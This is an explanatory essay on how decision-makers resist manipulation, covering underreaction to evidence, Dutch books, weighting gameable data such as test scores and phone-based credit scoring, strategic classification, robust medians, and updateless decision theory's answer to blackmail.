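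The general proof works the same way. If one of her probabilities lies outside the range of the correct ones, some bet looks good to her and bad at every correct probability. He offers only that bet, then raises the stakes. With more than two possible states, a plane that separates her belief from all the correct ones defines the bet. The result covers every overreaction only if there are no more possible observations than states.

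Now suppose she moves only to 0.6 and 0.4. The adversary can still get her to take a bad bet, such as one that wins 1.5 on red and loses 1 on blue. This bet breaks even at 0.4, so she is indifferent after a blue result, and von Beringe and Whitmeyer assume that an indifferent decision-maker does what the adversary prefers. She therefore bets after both results, losing 0.25 on average after a blue one and gaining 0.75 on average after a red one, for an average gain of 0.25 overall. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would bet only after a red result and gain 0.375 on average.

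| Bet (if red / if blue) | Ignores the test | Moves to 0.6 or 0.4 | Bayes: 0.7 or 0.3 | Moves to 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| +1 / −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +1 / −1.2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| +1.5 / −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

On three of these four bets, the person who overreacts does as well as a Bayesian. She is exploitable because the adversary picks the bet.

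Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that underreaction is safe by induction on the number of bets in the menu, but a shorter argument also works. The difference in expected payoff between the choice she makes after a result and the choice that was best under the prior is linear in the probability of red. Her new choice is no better than the old one at the prior, and no worse at her updated probability. The correct probability lies further in the same direction, so the new choice is no worse there either. After every result, then, she does at least as well as if she had ignored the test.

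This fits earlier work on misread evidence. Morris and Shin (1997) showed in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty* that an experiment can have negative value for someone who is wrong about how its results relate to the state of the world, and they gave an exact condition for when the experiment is still worth having. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) credits them and Luca Braghieri with the finding that information never hurts a person who underreacts.

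### What caution costs

Her loss from caution is the gap between the second and third columns of the table. On the +1.5/−1 bet it is 0.125, the full value of the test, so she might as well have ignored the test. On the +1/−2 bet she misses a gain of 0.05 because her probability of 0.6 is too low for her to accept.

A decision-maker who changes her mind by less than Bayes' rule says can also lose by getting better evidence. In an example of Whitmeyer's, she always moves half as far as she should. The good and bad states are equally likely at the start, and a bet wins 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad one, so it breaks even when the probability of the good state is 0.6. After a coarse test, the correct probability of the good state is 3/4 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. The favourable result moves her to 5/8, so she takes the bet, and she earns 5 on average over all results.

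A finer test splits the favourable result into a weak one, which should raise her probability to 5/8, and an equally common strong one, which should raise it to 7/8. After the weak result she raises it only to 9/16 and turns down a bet worth 1.25. Her average falls to 4.58, while a Bayesian would earn 5 with either test. She would do better to ignore the difference between the two favourable results. An adversary who chose how much detail to show her could reduce her gains this way, but he couldn't push her below what she would earn by ignoring the test.

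Whitmeyer (2023, latest version April 2026) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. He considers rules under which the final belief depends only on the correct probability, not on the signal that produced it. Among these, only Bayes' rule guarantees that more information never hurts and always helps in some decision. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of problems, with an exception for rules that are essentially Bayesian.

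### How little is safe?

The guarantee applies only when she moves her probability in the right direction. Suppose she suspects a trick and lowers her probability of red to 0.45 after a red result and to 0.4 after a blue one. The adversary offers a bet that wins 1 on blue and loses 1.1 on red. She takes it after either result and loses 0.05 on average, even though 0.45 is closer to the prior than the correct probability of 0.7 is. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer show that when there are only two possible results, underreacting to both is necessary and sufficient for safety.

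Shrinking the correct probability towards a fixed number is risky too. Someone who always halves the distance between the correct probability and 0.5 will say 0.6 when she should say 0.7. That is an underreaction if her prior was 0.5, but an overreaction if her prior was 0.8, because the evidence should have lowered it only to 0.7. A rule that depends only on the correct posterior is therefore safe for every prior only if it is Bayes' rule.

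Another danger is a mistaken prior. If half of all balls are red but she believes that 60% are, Bayes' rule takes her to 0.78 after a red result and 0.39 after a blue one. The first is an overreaction, because the correct figure is 0.7. If she moves only half as far from 0.6, she reaches 0.69 and just under 0.50, and both are safe. If she moves a quarter as far, she reaches only 0.55 after a blue result, which is still above the true prior of 0.5. In this example she is safe only if she moves between 48% and 56% of the way, and she would need to know the true prior to work that out.

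Occasionally misreading the evidence is enough to make her exploitable. Suppose she mistakes one blue result in ten for red and otherwise updates perfectly. A bet that wins 3 on red and loses 7 on blue breaks even when the probability of red is 0.7. If she accepts it whenever she thinks she has seen red, she breaks even on average when she has read the result correctly and loses 4 on average when she hasn't, for an average loss of 0.2 per round. Random variation in how much she underreacts does no harm, however, as long as her estimate always stays between the prior and the correct value.

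She also has to know how reliable the evidence is, and an adversary can change that by tampering with it. If she treats the 80% test as a 65% test, she is safe as long as its true accuracy is at least 65%, so the adversary can falsify up to 19% of the results without making her overreact. If he falsifies 37.5% of them, the results carry no information, so any change in her belief is an overreaction and only ignoring the test would protect her. He can then offer her a bet of +1 on red against −1.5 on blue, which she will take after every red report, losing an average of 0.125 per test.

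Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that safety may explain why people so often underreact in laboratory experiments. But in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. An adversary can exploit the overreaction by aiming his bets at the weak signals and raising the stakes.

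### An adversary who sees the evidence

The classical argument for Bayes' rule assumes a more powerful opponent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. David Lewis constructed one against anyone who plans to change her mind by more or less than Bayes' rule says, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the bets.

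Against the person who moves to 0.6 instead of 0.7, it works as follows. Before the test, a bookie sells her three tickets at prices that she considers fair:

- For 0.35, a ticket that pays 1 if the result and the ball are both red.
- For 0.35, a ticket that pays 0.70 if the result is blue.
- For 0.05, a ticket that pays 0.10 if the result is red.

She has paid 0.75. If the result is blue, she collects 0.70 and has lost 0.05. If the result is red, she collects 0.10 from the third ticket and still holds the first, which now pays 1 if the ball is red. She values that ticket at 0.60, so the bookie buys it back at that price. She has received 0.70 in all and has again lost 0.05.

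The three tickets were also fairly priced under the correct probabilities, so her expected loss comes entirely from the buyback, when she sells a ticket worth 0.70 for 0.60. The buyback happens half the time, and the other tickets only spread the loss over both results.

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer's adversary can also offer to pay her 0.60 for a promise of 1 if the ball is red. But he has to make the offer without knowing the result, whereas the bookie makes his only when the result is red. By accepting, she loses 0.10 after a red result, when the promise is worth 0.70, and gains 0.30 after a blue one, when it is worth only 0.30.

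Underreaction therefore protects her only while the adversary doesn't know what she saw. If he does know, staying close to the prior exposes her, and ignoring the test exposes her more. After a red result, someone whose probability is still 0.5 would sell a promise worth 0.70 for 0.50. A Bayesian would demand 0.70 and lose nothing.

The Dutch book argument works only if the bookie knows in advance how the decision-maker will depart from Bayes' rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It therefore applies to someone with a fixed plan for revising her beliefs, but not to someone who departs from the rule without planning to. The decision-maker can also avoid the loss by refusing to bet.

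Conditioning doesn't always protect her either. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the theorem requires the things she might learn to be mutually exclusive. When they aren't, she can be exploited, like the prisoner who takes the jailer's answer at face value. His estimate of his chance of execution drops from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. So even a bookie who doesn't know the name can sell him a ticket on his own execution for 2/3 before he hears it and buy the ticket back for 1/2 afterwards, for a certain profit of 1/6.

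### When evidence keeps arriving

Underreaction is guaranteed to be safe only for a single observation followed by a single menu. After a red result, the cautious guesser's probability is 0.6 when Bayes' rule gives 0.7. She therefore starts the next round with a mistaken prior, and updating only part of the way is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

A source that controls the timing of evidence also gains influence over her. Suppose she always moves half as far as Bayes' rule says, and a piece of evidence should take her from 0.5 to 0.99. If it arrives all at once, she stops at about 0.75. If the source divides it into ten equally strong pieces, she ends up at about 0.90. That is closer to 0.99, but the source has decided how far she moves. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proves that a receiver's updating rule must be "divisible" for spreading evidence over time never to change what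 a sender can achieve. A divisible rule gives the same answer whether signals arrive together or one by one.

Repeated messages can also overcome her caution. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who eventually reach any probability that a sender's messages repeatedly support. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and each message should move her to 0.7 under Bayes' rule. If she moves only half the remaining distance each time, she goes to 0.6, then 0.65, then 0.675.

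If nobody manipulates the data, this persistence works in her favour. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, consider a person who receives endless independent observations from a fixed random process and whose prior gives the true description of that process positive probability. After each observation, her new belief is a weighted average of her old belief and the Bayesian update. The weight on the old belief is positive if she underreacts and negative if she overreacts. They prove that a person who underreacts will eventually forecast as accurately as a Bayesian, as long as the weight on her old belief never approaches one, the point at which she would stop learning.

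A person who overreacts to evidence may instead become certain of something false. On average, new evidence raises the probability they assign to the truth, whether they underreact or overreact. But overreaction makes that probability swing more widely, and the swings can drive it to zero. Epstein and colleagues originally argued that this would happen more than half the time in their example, but their published correction shows only that it happens with positive probability.

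A person who underreacts to evidence can still go wrong if the amount she underreacts depends on which hypothesis the evidence favours. Suppose she knows that an urn contains either 70% red balls or 70% blue ones, and it is actually mostly blue. She draws balls one at a time, putting each back. When she draws a red ball, she updates fully by Bayes' rule, but when she draws a blue one, she changes her probability by only a fifth as much as the rule requires. Each red ball multiplies the odds of "mostly red" by 7/3, while each blue ball lowers them by at most 21%. In ten typical draws, with three red balls and seven blue ones, the odds of the false hypothesis more than double. If she keeps drawing, she will end up certain of it, although she never overreacts. Epstein and colleagues prove that this kind of selective underreaction can lead to false forecasts, and their guarantee requires her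 to fix how much she will underreact before she sees the observation.

Underreaction can even beat Bayes' rule if the truth is not among the possibilities the decision-maker considers. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that non-Bayesian updating can do better in such cases. Suppose a coin is fair, but she thinks it lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. If she follows Bayes' rule, in the long run she will usually be almost certain of one or the other, and so forecast close to 0.4 or 0.6. If she moves only half as far as Bayes' rule says, she keeps drifting back towards the middle. When she is nearly sure of 60%, a head multiplies the probability of the rival hypothesis by about 0.83 and a tail multiplies it by 1.25, so a head and a tail together leave it about 4% higher. Under Bayes' rule the two would cancel. Her forecasts therefore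 tend to stay closer to the correct 0.5 when she underreacts.

Massari finds that in a market where traders bet against each other, this advantage can let a sufficiently cautious trader take all of a Bayesian's wealth. But if the true model is among those the traders consider, no other rule is more accurate than Bayes' rule.

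## How much weight should data get when its subjects can game it?

In all these cases, the evidence is equally reliable however much weight the decision-maker gives it. But when the people she is judging produce the evidence, giving it more weight can make it less reliable. If a college gives larger scholarships for higher test scores, applicants will pay for coaching, and the more a point is worth, the more coaching they will buy. Some applicants gain far more from coaching than others, so the scores become a poorer guide to aptitude as the college gives them more weight.

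Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe an applicant's score with one equation:

x = η + mβγ.

An applicant's aptitude, η (eta), is also the score he would get without coaching. His gaming skill, γ (gamma), covers both his talent for studying to the test and his access to help. The number m measures how easily applicants in general can raise their scores, and β (beta) is the weight the college gives the score, so each extra point adds β to the scholarship.

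The equation follows from how many points the applicant chooses to add. Suppose that once he has added g points, the next costs him g/(mγ), so each point costs more than the last. He adds points until the next one costs β, which happens at g = mβγ. If β is zero, he buys no coaching and his score equals his aptitude.

The college wants each scholarship to match the student's aptitude, and its loss is the squared difference between the two. Coaching doesn't improve aptitude. The college can subtract the average effect of coaching from everyone's award, but it can't tell whether a particular high score comes from aptitude or from gaming skill.

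### Information lost and information misused

Suppose aptitude and gaming skill each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and m = 1. The average loss is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving aptitude too little weight. The second comes from differences in coaching, which add β² to the variance of the scores and then affect the scholarships through the weight β placed on those scores.

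Frankel and Kartik also split the total loss another way. Given the scores that a weight of β produces, an ordinary regression of aptitude on scores would give a weight of 1/(1 + β²). Even with that weight, the college would lose β²/(1 + β²), because gaming has destroyed some of the information in the scores. Any further loss comes from using a lower weight, which leaves information unused, or a higher one, which puts too much trust in the scores.

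| Weight on the score | Information lost to gaming | Information misused | Total loss | Total loss if nobody games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full trust) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.68 (self-consistent) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.101 |
| 0.59 (best committed) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.168 |
| 0.40 | 0.138 | 0.248 | 0.386 | 0.360 |
| 0 (ignoring) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The college does no better by trusting the scores fully than by ignoring them. If it trusts them fully, half the variation in scores comes from coaching, but the college treats all of it as aptitude. If it ignores them, the scores measure aptitude perfectly, but the college doesn't use them. Any weight in between does better than either.

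A weight of 0.68 is self-consistent, because a regression on the scores it produces gives 0.68 again, but the college can do better with a lower weight. If it cuts the weight by 0.01, applicants game less and the information loss falls by 0.0064, while using slightly the wrong weight adds a loss of only 0.0004. If it cuts the weight by 0.1, the gain is about ten times as large, at 0.064, but the added loss is about ninety times as large, at 0.036. Economists call the gain first-order, because it grows in proportion to the cut, and the added loss second-order, because it grows roughly with the square of the cut. A small enough cut therefore always leaves the college better off.

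The best cut in this example is fairly modest, at 14%. Frankel and Kartik show that when aptitude and gaming skill are uncorrelated, the best weight is always more than 79% of the self-consistent one, however easy the scores are to game.

The last column of the table shows the loss from this protection when nobody games the test. A weight of 0.59 loses 0.168, while full trust loses nothing. Suppose the college must set the weight before it knows whether applicants can game the test, but can correct for the average score afterwards. Full trust is better than 0.59 only if the chance of gaming is below about 19%. If the chance is 50%, the best weight is 0.68.

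The college's underreaction makes the evidence better. Underreaction also protected von Beringe and Whitmeyer's decision-maker from bad bets, but it didn't change the evidence she received.

### Why a promise is needed

Once applicants have sat the test, the college has a reason to break its promise to use a weight of 0.59. The scores it gets under that promise justify a weight of 0.74, and switching would reduce its loss from 0.289 to 0.258. But applicants who expect the switch will buy more coaching, so the college benefits from the lower weight only if applicants believe it will keep its promise.

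A college that re-estimates the weight each year will miss the best weight, 0.59. If it starts with full trust, its weights will be 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and will eventually settle at 0.68. It comes close to the best weight in the fourth year, but moves away again when it re-estimates from the scores.

Commitment can help far more than it does in this example. Suppose m = 1/4 and the sellers with the worst products are the best at buying fake reviews, so that γ = −η. Apart from the average boost, a product's rating is η(1 − β/4). At a weight of 2, fake reviews halve the differences between ratings, and the weight doubles them again, which recovers quality exactly. At a weight of 4, every product has the same rating. If m rises to 0.26 and the correlation is −0.999 instead of −1, the only self-consistent weight is about 3.8, which loses 0.97 out of a possible 1, while a committed weight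 of 2 loses 0.004. A platform that started at 2 and re-estimated would see that the ratings had moved closer together, infer that each remaining difference meant more, and raise the weight, which would bring the ratings even closer.

When hundreds of colleges use the same test, no single college gains by promising to give it less weight. Applicants buy coaching according to what a point is worth across all the colleges, so a college that cut its own weight would receive the same coached scores as its rivals and make worse use of them. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the self-consistent weight, and see a possible role for government intervention. A dominant search engine is in a better position, because websites game its particular rules and would respond if it changed them.

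### When gaming hides nothing

Coaching hurts the college only because some applicants get more out of it than others. If everyone had the same gaming skill, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the college could subtract that amount and trust the scores fully. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, make this point about prediction in general, and add that people may still waste much effort on gaming. In the example, if gaming skill were equal, a college that cut the weight to 0.59 would lose 0.168 with no benefit.

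Gaming can also leave the information intact if the people who deserve more find gaming easier. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling rests on this idea: able workers can prove their ability by getting qualifications that others would find harder to get. Suppose γ equals η, so that the most able applicants are also the best at gaming the test. A score is then η(1 + β), and a weight of 0.618 recovers η exactly. That weight is also self-consistent, so the college doesn't need to commit to it in advance. Cutting it to 0.5 would cause a loss of 0.0625. Björkegren and colleagues note that gaming can even improve predictions, when how easily people can game helps predict what the decision-maker wants to know.

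The case for caution also weakens if the college values gaming skill itself, perhaps because students who prepare well for a test also prepare well for later courses. When skill and aptitude are uncorrelated and m = 1, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that the college should give scores more weight than the self-consistent rule does once gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of the quality it wants to match. But a government that cares about the effort people waste on gaming has an extra reason to cut the weight.

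### Several kinds of data

Most decisions use several pieces of data, some easier to game than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely more on the length of borrowers' credit history and less on the share of available credit they are using, if the history is harder to manipulate. Ian Ball has extended their model to many features. According to Frankel and Kartik, he finds that under certain conditions the best committed rule responds less to every feature than the self-consistent rule does.

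Ball also considers an intermediary that combines the features into a single score. The lender can use the score however it likes, but the intermediary has already fixed each feature's weight in it. Coarsening the data this way supplies some of the commitment the lender lacks.

Ordinary regression can predict badly when people change their behaviour in response to it, as a simulation in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) shows. The regression uses three behaviours to predict an outcome. The first is the best predictor but the easiest to fake, and half the population finds faking ten times as easy as the other half does. The regression gives the first behaviour a weight of 3.01 and the other two 0.10 each. Its squared error is 0.25 if nobody changes their behaviour, but about 4,200 once people respond to these weights.

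Retraining the rule on the new behaviour doesn't solve the problem. The second rule has an error of about 1,500 once people respond to it, the third is almost the same as the first, and further retraining keeps alternating between the two kinds. A rule that anticipates gaming, with weights of 0.29, 0.50 and −0.01, has an error of 6.9 when people respond to it. If nobody gamed the data, its error would be 7.3, about thirty times that of ordinary regression. Björkegren and colleagues chose the settings to make gaming matter a great deal.

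Shrinking every weight can remove the wrong feature, so a decision-maker still has to work out which features people can fake. The lasso, a common statistical method, penalises large weights and drops features that add little to the prediction. In a second simulation, with two features, the lasso dropped the harder-to-fake feature first because it was slightly less predictive in the original data.

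Giving less weight to a feature can help even if people keep gaming it just as much. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) distinguishes features that merely correlate with quality from those that cause it. If the correlated features count for less, people compete harder on the causal ones, which the best candidates can improve more easily than others.

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, under which each extra point always has the same effect. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*, by Tang, Ho and Liu, offers some support for this restriction. In their model, every non-linear rule can be replaced by a linear one that guarantees the decision-maker at least as good a result, although finding the best linear rule is generally computationally hard.

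### Raising the bar, and tossing a coin

Many decisions are yes or no. When the people being judged can game the data, computer scientists call the problem of making these decisions "strategic classification", after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three co-authors. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the paper shows that finding a near-optimal rule is computationally hard in general, and gives an efficient method for cases where the cost of gaming takes certain forms.

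Sometimes raising the pass mark is enough to offset gaming. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), people score from 1 to 100, and those with a true score of at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and each faked point subtracts 1/3 from that. If the pass mark is 52, someone with a true 49 would have to fake three points, which would cancel the whole benefit, so they don't bother. Those with a true 50 or 51 need to fake only one or two points, so they do, and the rule accepts exactly the qualified people.

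Here too, gaming doesn't destroy any information, but some qualified people have to game their scores to get a result they already deserved. If nobody could game the scores, a pass mark of 52 would wrongly reject those with 50 or 51. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) uses a similar model of test scores, in which a decision-maker can gain by setting the pass mark above the true standard but only loses by setting it below.

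Raising the score required for acceptance fails when unqualified people still gain by faking the highest possible score. Suppose half the population has a true score of 1 and half has a true score of 2, and only the 2s are qualified. Faking a 2 lowers a person's utility by 0.5, which is less than they gain from being accepted. If the rule accepts everyone who shows a 2, everyone will show one, so the rule is right half the time, and no other fixed rule does better.

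Braverman and Garg propose accepting everyone who shows a 2 and tossing a coin for everyone who shows a 1. Faking a 2 then raises a person's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which equals the cost of faking it, so nobody does. The rule is right about all the qualified people and half of the others, so its accuracy is 75%. If nobody could fake a score, a fixed rule would be right every time, and the coin toss would lower accuracy by 25 percentage points.

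Randomising has the same weakness as putting a low weight on test scores. Once people have shown their true scores, the decision-maker would like to reject everyone with a score of 1. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions about gaming costs, the decision-maker can always gain by departing from a randomised rule that is more accurate than every fixed rule. They also point out that the law may require identical applicants to receive identical decisions. Björkegren and colleagues object that randomising defeats one purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how an institution will judge them.

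Noisier data can remove the need for a promise. Suppose the test is wrong a quarter of the time in each direction, and applicants can change the performance it measures but not its errors. An applicant with a true 2 then scores 2 with probability 0.75, and one with a true 1 scores 2 with probability 0.25. As before, faking raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5, so nobody does it. Accepting every 2 and rejecting every 1 is right 75% of the time, and the decision-maker has no reason to depart from this rule afterwards, because the score is still the best evidence.

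Braverman and Garg think restricting what institutions can see may be easier than making them disregard what they have seen. They also give examples in which noise makes decisions fairer across groups that differ in how easily they can game the data, and sometimes more accurate overall.

### Many readings, some of them false

When an adversary controls only some of many readings of the same quantity, a decision-maker can also limit the adversary's influence by using the median (the middle value when the readings are in order) instead of the average. Suppose 100 honest readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the adversary replaces one with a value 1,000 above the true figure, the average rises by about 10, while the median typically moves by less than 0.03.

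An estimate's breakdown point is the share of readings an adversary must control to move the estimate as far as he likes. He needs only one reading to do this to an average, so its breakdown point approaches zero as the number of readings grows. He needs half the readings to do it to a median, because the median in effect uses only whether each distant reading lies above or below the middle.

When all the readings are honest, the median is less precise than the average. With normally distributed data, its variance in a large sample is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the average, so a decision-maker who uses the median needs about 57% more readings to be equally precise. A compromise is to discard the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the readings and average the rest. This needs only about 6% more honest readings than the plain average, but its breakdown point is 10%.

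An adversary can still do damage below the breakdown point. If he replaces 10% of the readings with very high values, the median rises to a value above 5/9 of the honest readings, which is 0.14 standard deviations too high. If he replaces 40%, the median is 0.97 standard deviations too high. Collecting more readings does not reduce these errors if he controls the same share of them.

Medians also rely on an honest majority, so they would do little to protect the college. All its applicants have a reason to buy coaching, and coaching raises the median of an applicant's scores just as it raises the average.

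### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested reweighting data on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that set loan amounts by analysing phone use, and some borrowers learn to game the apps. Bloomberg reported that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people according to its guesses about traits such as income or intelligence.

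The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, and in others the app offered them a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The payments showed how easy each behaviour was to change. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during the working day. People at the 90th percentile of gaming skill found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

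The researchers then trained two kinds of rule, a standard lasso and one that allowed for the gaming it was likely to cause, each using at most three features. To predict income, the lasso subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The adjusted rule reduced the weight on texts sent to 0.107 cents, but the weight on calls only to 0.542 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

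In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. It randomly assigned them to one of the two rules, and either told them only which characteristic it was predicting or also showed them the formula and a calculator. The typical errors in payment (root mean squared errors, in dollars) across all the characteristics were as follows:

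| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Participants know only what the app is guessing | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Participants see the formula | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The adjustment raised the error by about 2% when nobody had a reason to game, and reduced it by 11% when participants could see the formula. It would reduce average squared error if people knew the formula in more than roughly one case in nine and behaved normally in the rest. Compared with leaving the standard rule unpublished, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while switching to the adjusted rule and publishing that raised it by 9.3%.

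These results have several limitations. The adjusted rule's advantage was statistically significant across all the characteristics together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495). Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so most of the error in the table has nothing to do with gaming. The researchers' model predicted that publishing the standard rule would raise its error to 7.78, but the actual error was 4.64. The prediction for the adjusted rule was much closer, at 4.02 against an actual 4.13. Real borrowers, with larger sums at stake and months to experiment, might game a lender's rule more than the participants did.

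Participants needed the formula to game the rules effectively. About 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded when participants saw the formula, compared with 38.5% when they knew only what the app was guessing. Secrecy therefore worked in the short run, but a lender that relies on it can be gamed if somebody discovers the rule.

Björkegren and colleagues also used their data to simulate simpler remedies. Excluding the features that were easiest to fake made the rules harder to game, but sometimes less accurate, because those features still contained useful information. In extreme cases, it left the lasso with no useful features. Repeated retraining performed almost as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For intelligence, the retrained rule eventually did worse than one that had never been retrained.

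The adjusted rule requires an estimate of how easily people can fake each behaviour, and the experiment used to estimate this was expensive. A survey may sometimes be good enough. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payment for each behaviour. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, they simulated rules based on those guesses. For income, the survey-based rule achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the experimental estimates made possible. For intelligence, it achieved none, but the possible improvement was tiny.

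### Too much trust and too much suspicion

People without a formula for weighting manipulable data can give it too much or too little weight. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets in which traders bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. A rich trader with a biased view can push the price away from the truth for a while. The distortion is larger and lasts longer if other traders follow the crowd and learn slowly, because they repeat the error instead of betting against it.

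In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who could use a market's price to choose a policy made the opposite mistake. When some traders had a reason to manipulate the price, the managers made too little use of the information it still contained. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated the price.

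## Can an agent keep the information and still resist manipulation by choosing its policy in advance?

The college that gains from putting a low weight on test scores must bind itself not to raise the weight once the scores arrive. An updateless agent would not need to bind herself. She reads all the evidence but follows the policy that looked best under her prior, even if another action looks better now. An agent who fixes a minimax policy in advance does the same, but chooses the policy by its worst-case result rather than its average result.

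Most decision-makers condition first and then choose the best action. An updateless agent compares whole policies. She picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s) × U(π, s),

where U(π, s) is her payoff in state s if she follows π and everyone else responds to π. When an observation arrives, she does whatever π prescribes for it.

If nobody responds to her policy, the two methods agree. The sum then splits into a separate part for each observation, as in the proof of Good's theorem, and the best policy is to take the best action for each observation. In the sealed-box example, she follows the 80% test under both methods. Updatelessness therefore doesn't reduce her expected payoff when her prior is sound and nobody reacts to her policy. The methods can differ when her policy affects which observations she gets, or what she earns in states she later rules out.

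Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a generalisation of it called functional decision theory. An agent following this theory asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere it is used, including in the mind of someone predicting her. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) analyses functional decision theory as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of causality.

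### A blackmailer who can predict

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict perfectly whether the victim would pay, and she starts the program only if she predicts payment.

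A victim who conditions on the blackmail letter and then compares her options will pay the smaller sum, so the blackmailer sends it. An updateless victim compares policies instead, and finds that a policy of paying costs her $1,000 while refusing costs nothing, because the blackmailer then leaves her alone. She is as poor a target as Schelling's unreachable victim, but she can still receive and read messages.

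Her refusal depends on the numbers. Suppose the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. If this happens to 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. If it happens to 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, and the updateless victim pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second figure as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

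*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as costless commitment. In its example, a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if he expects her to pay him once they reach town. A traveller who would refuse to pay on arrival wishes she could make a binding promise, but one who would pay anyway needs no promise if the driver can tell that she would. This works better the more accurately the other side predicts. An updateless victim's policy does not deter a blackmailer who cannot predict it at all, just as being unreachable does not protect Schelling's target from threats if the extortionist wrongly thinks he can reach him.

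An agent that updates on evidence and then chooses the best action could commit to refusing blackmail before any blackmailer appears. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show a gap in this solution with an AI system that trades shares and can rewrite its own code. A blackmailer copies the original code and uses it to predict whether the system would pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The system then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If it considers only what rewriting itself would cause, it has no reason to do so, because the blackmailer already has the copy. He can predict from the copy that the system won't rewrite itself, so he goes ahead with the blackmail.

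### Termites and the honest letter

Soares and Fallenstein also devised a problem, now known as XOR blackmail, that separates the effect of conditioning from the effect of how a person evaluates her options afterwards. In the usual version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. Suppose she gives the rumour a probability of 1%. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether it is true, and also predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He sends a letter asking for the money only if exactly one of these is true:

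- She has no termites and would pay.
- She has termites and would refuse.

The letter explains all this.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Neither policy affects whether the homeowner has termites. A policy of paying changes only the circumstances in which she gets the letter, and it costs her $990 on average. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the AI trader has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal and is asked for $100 million in the letter. A policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for refusing.

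Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news. Once the letter has arrived, paying would mean the homeowner has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean she has them and loses $1,000,000. An evidential homeowner therefore pays, and she gets such a letter whenever she has no termites.

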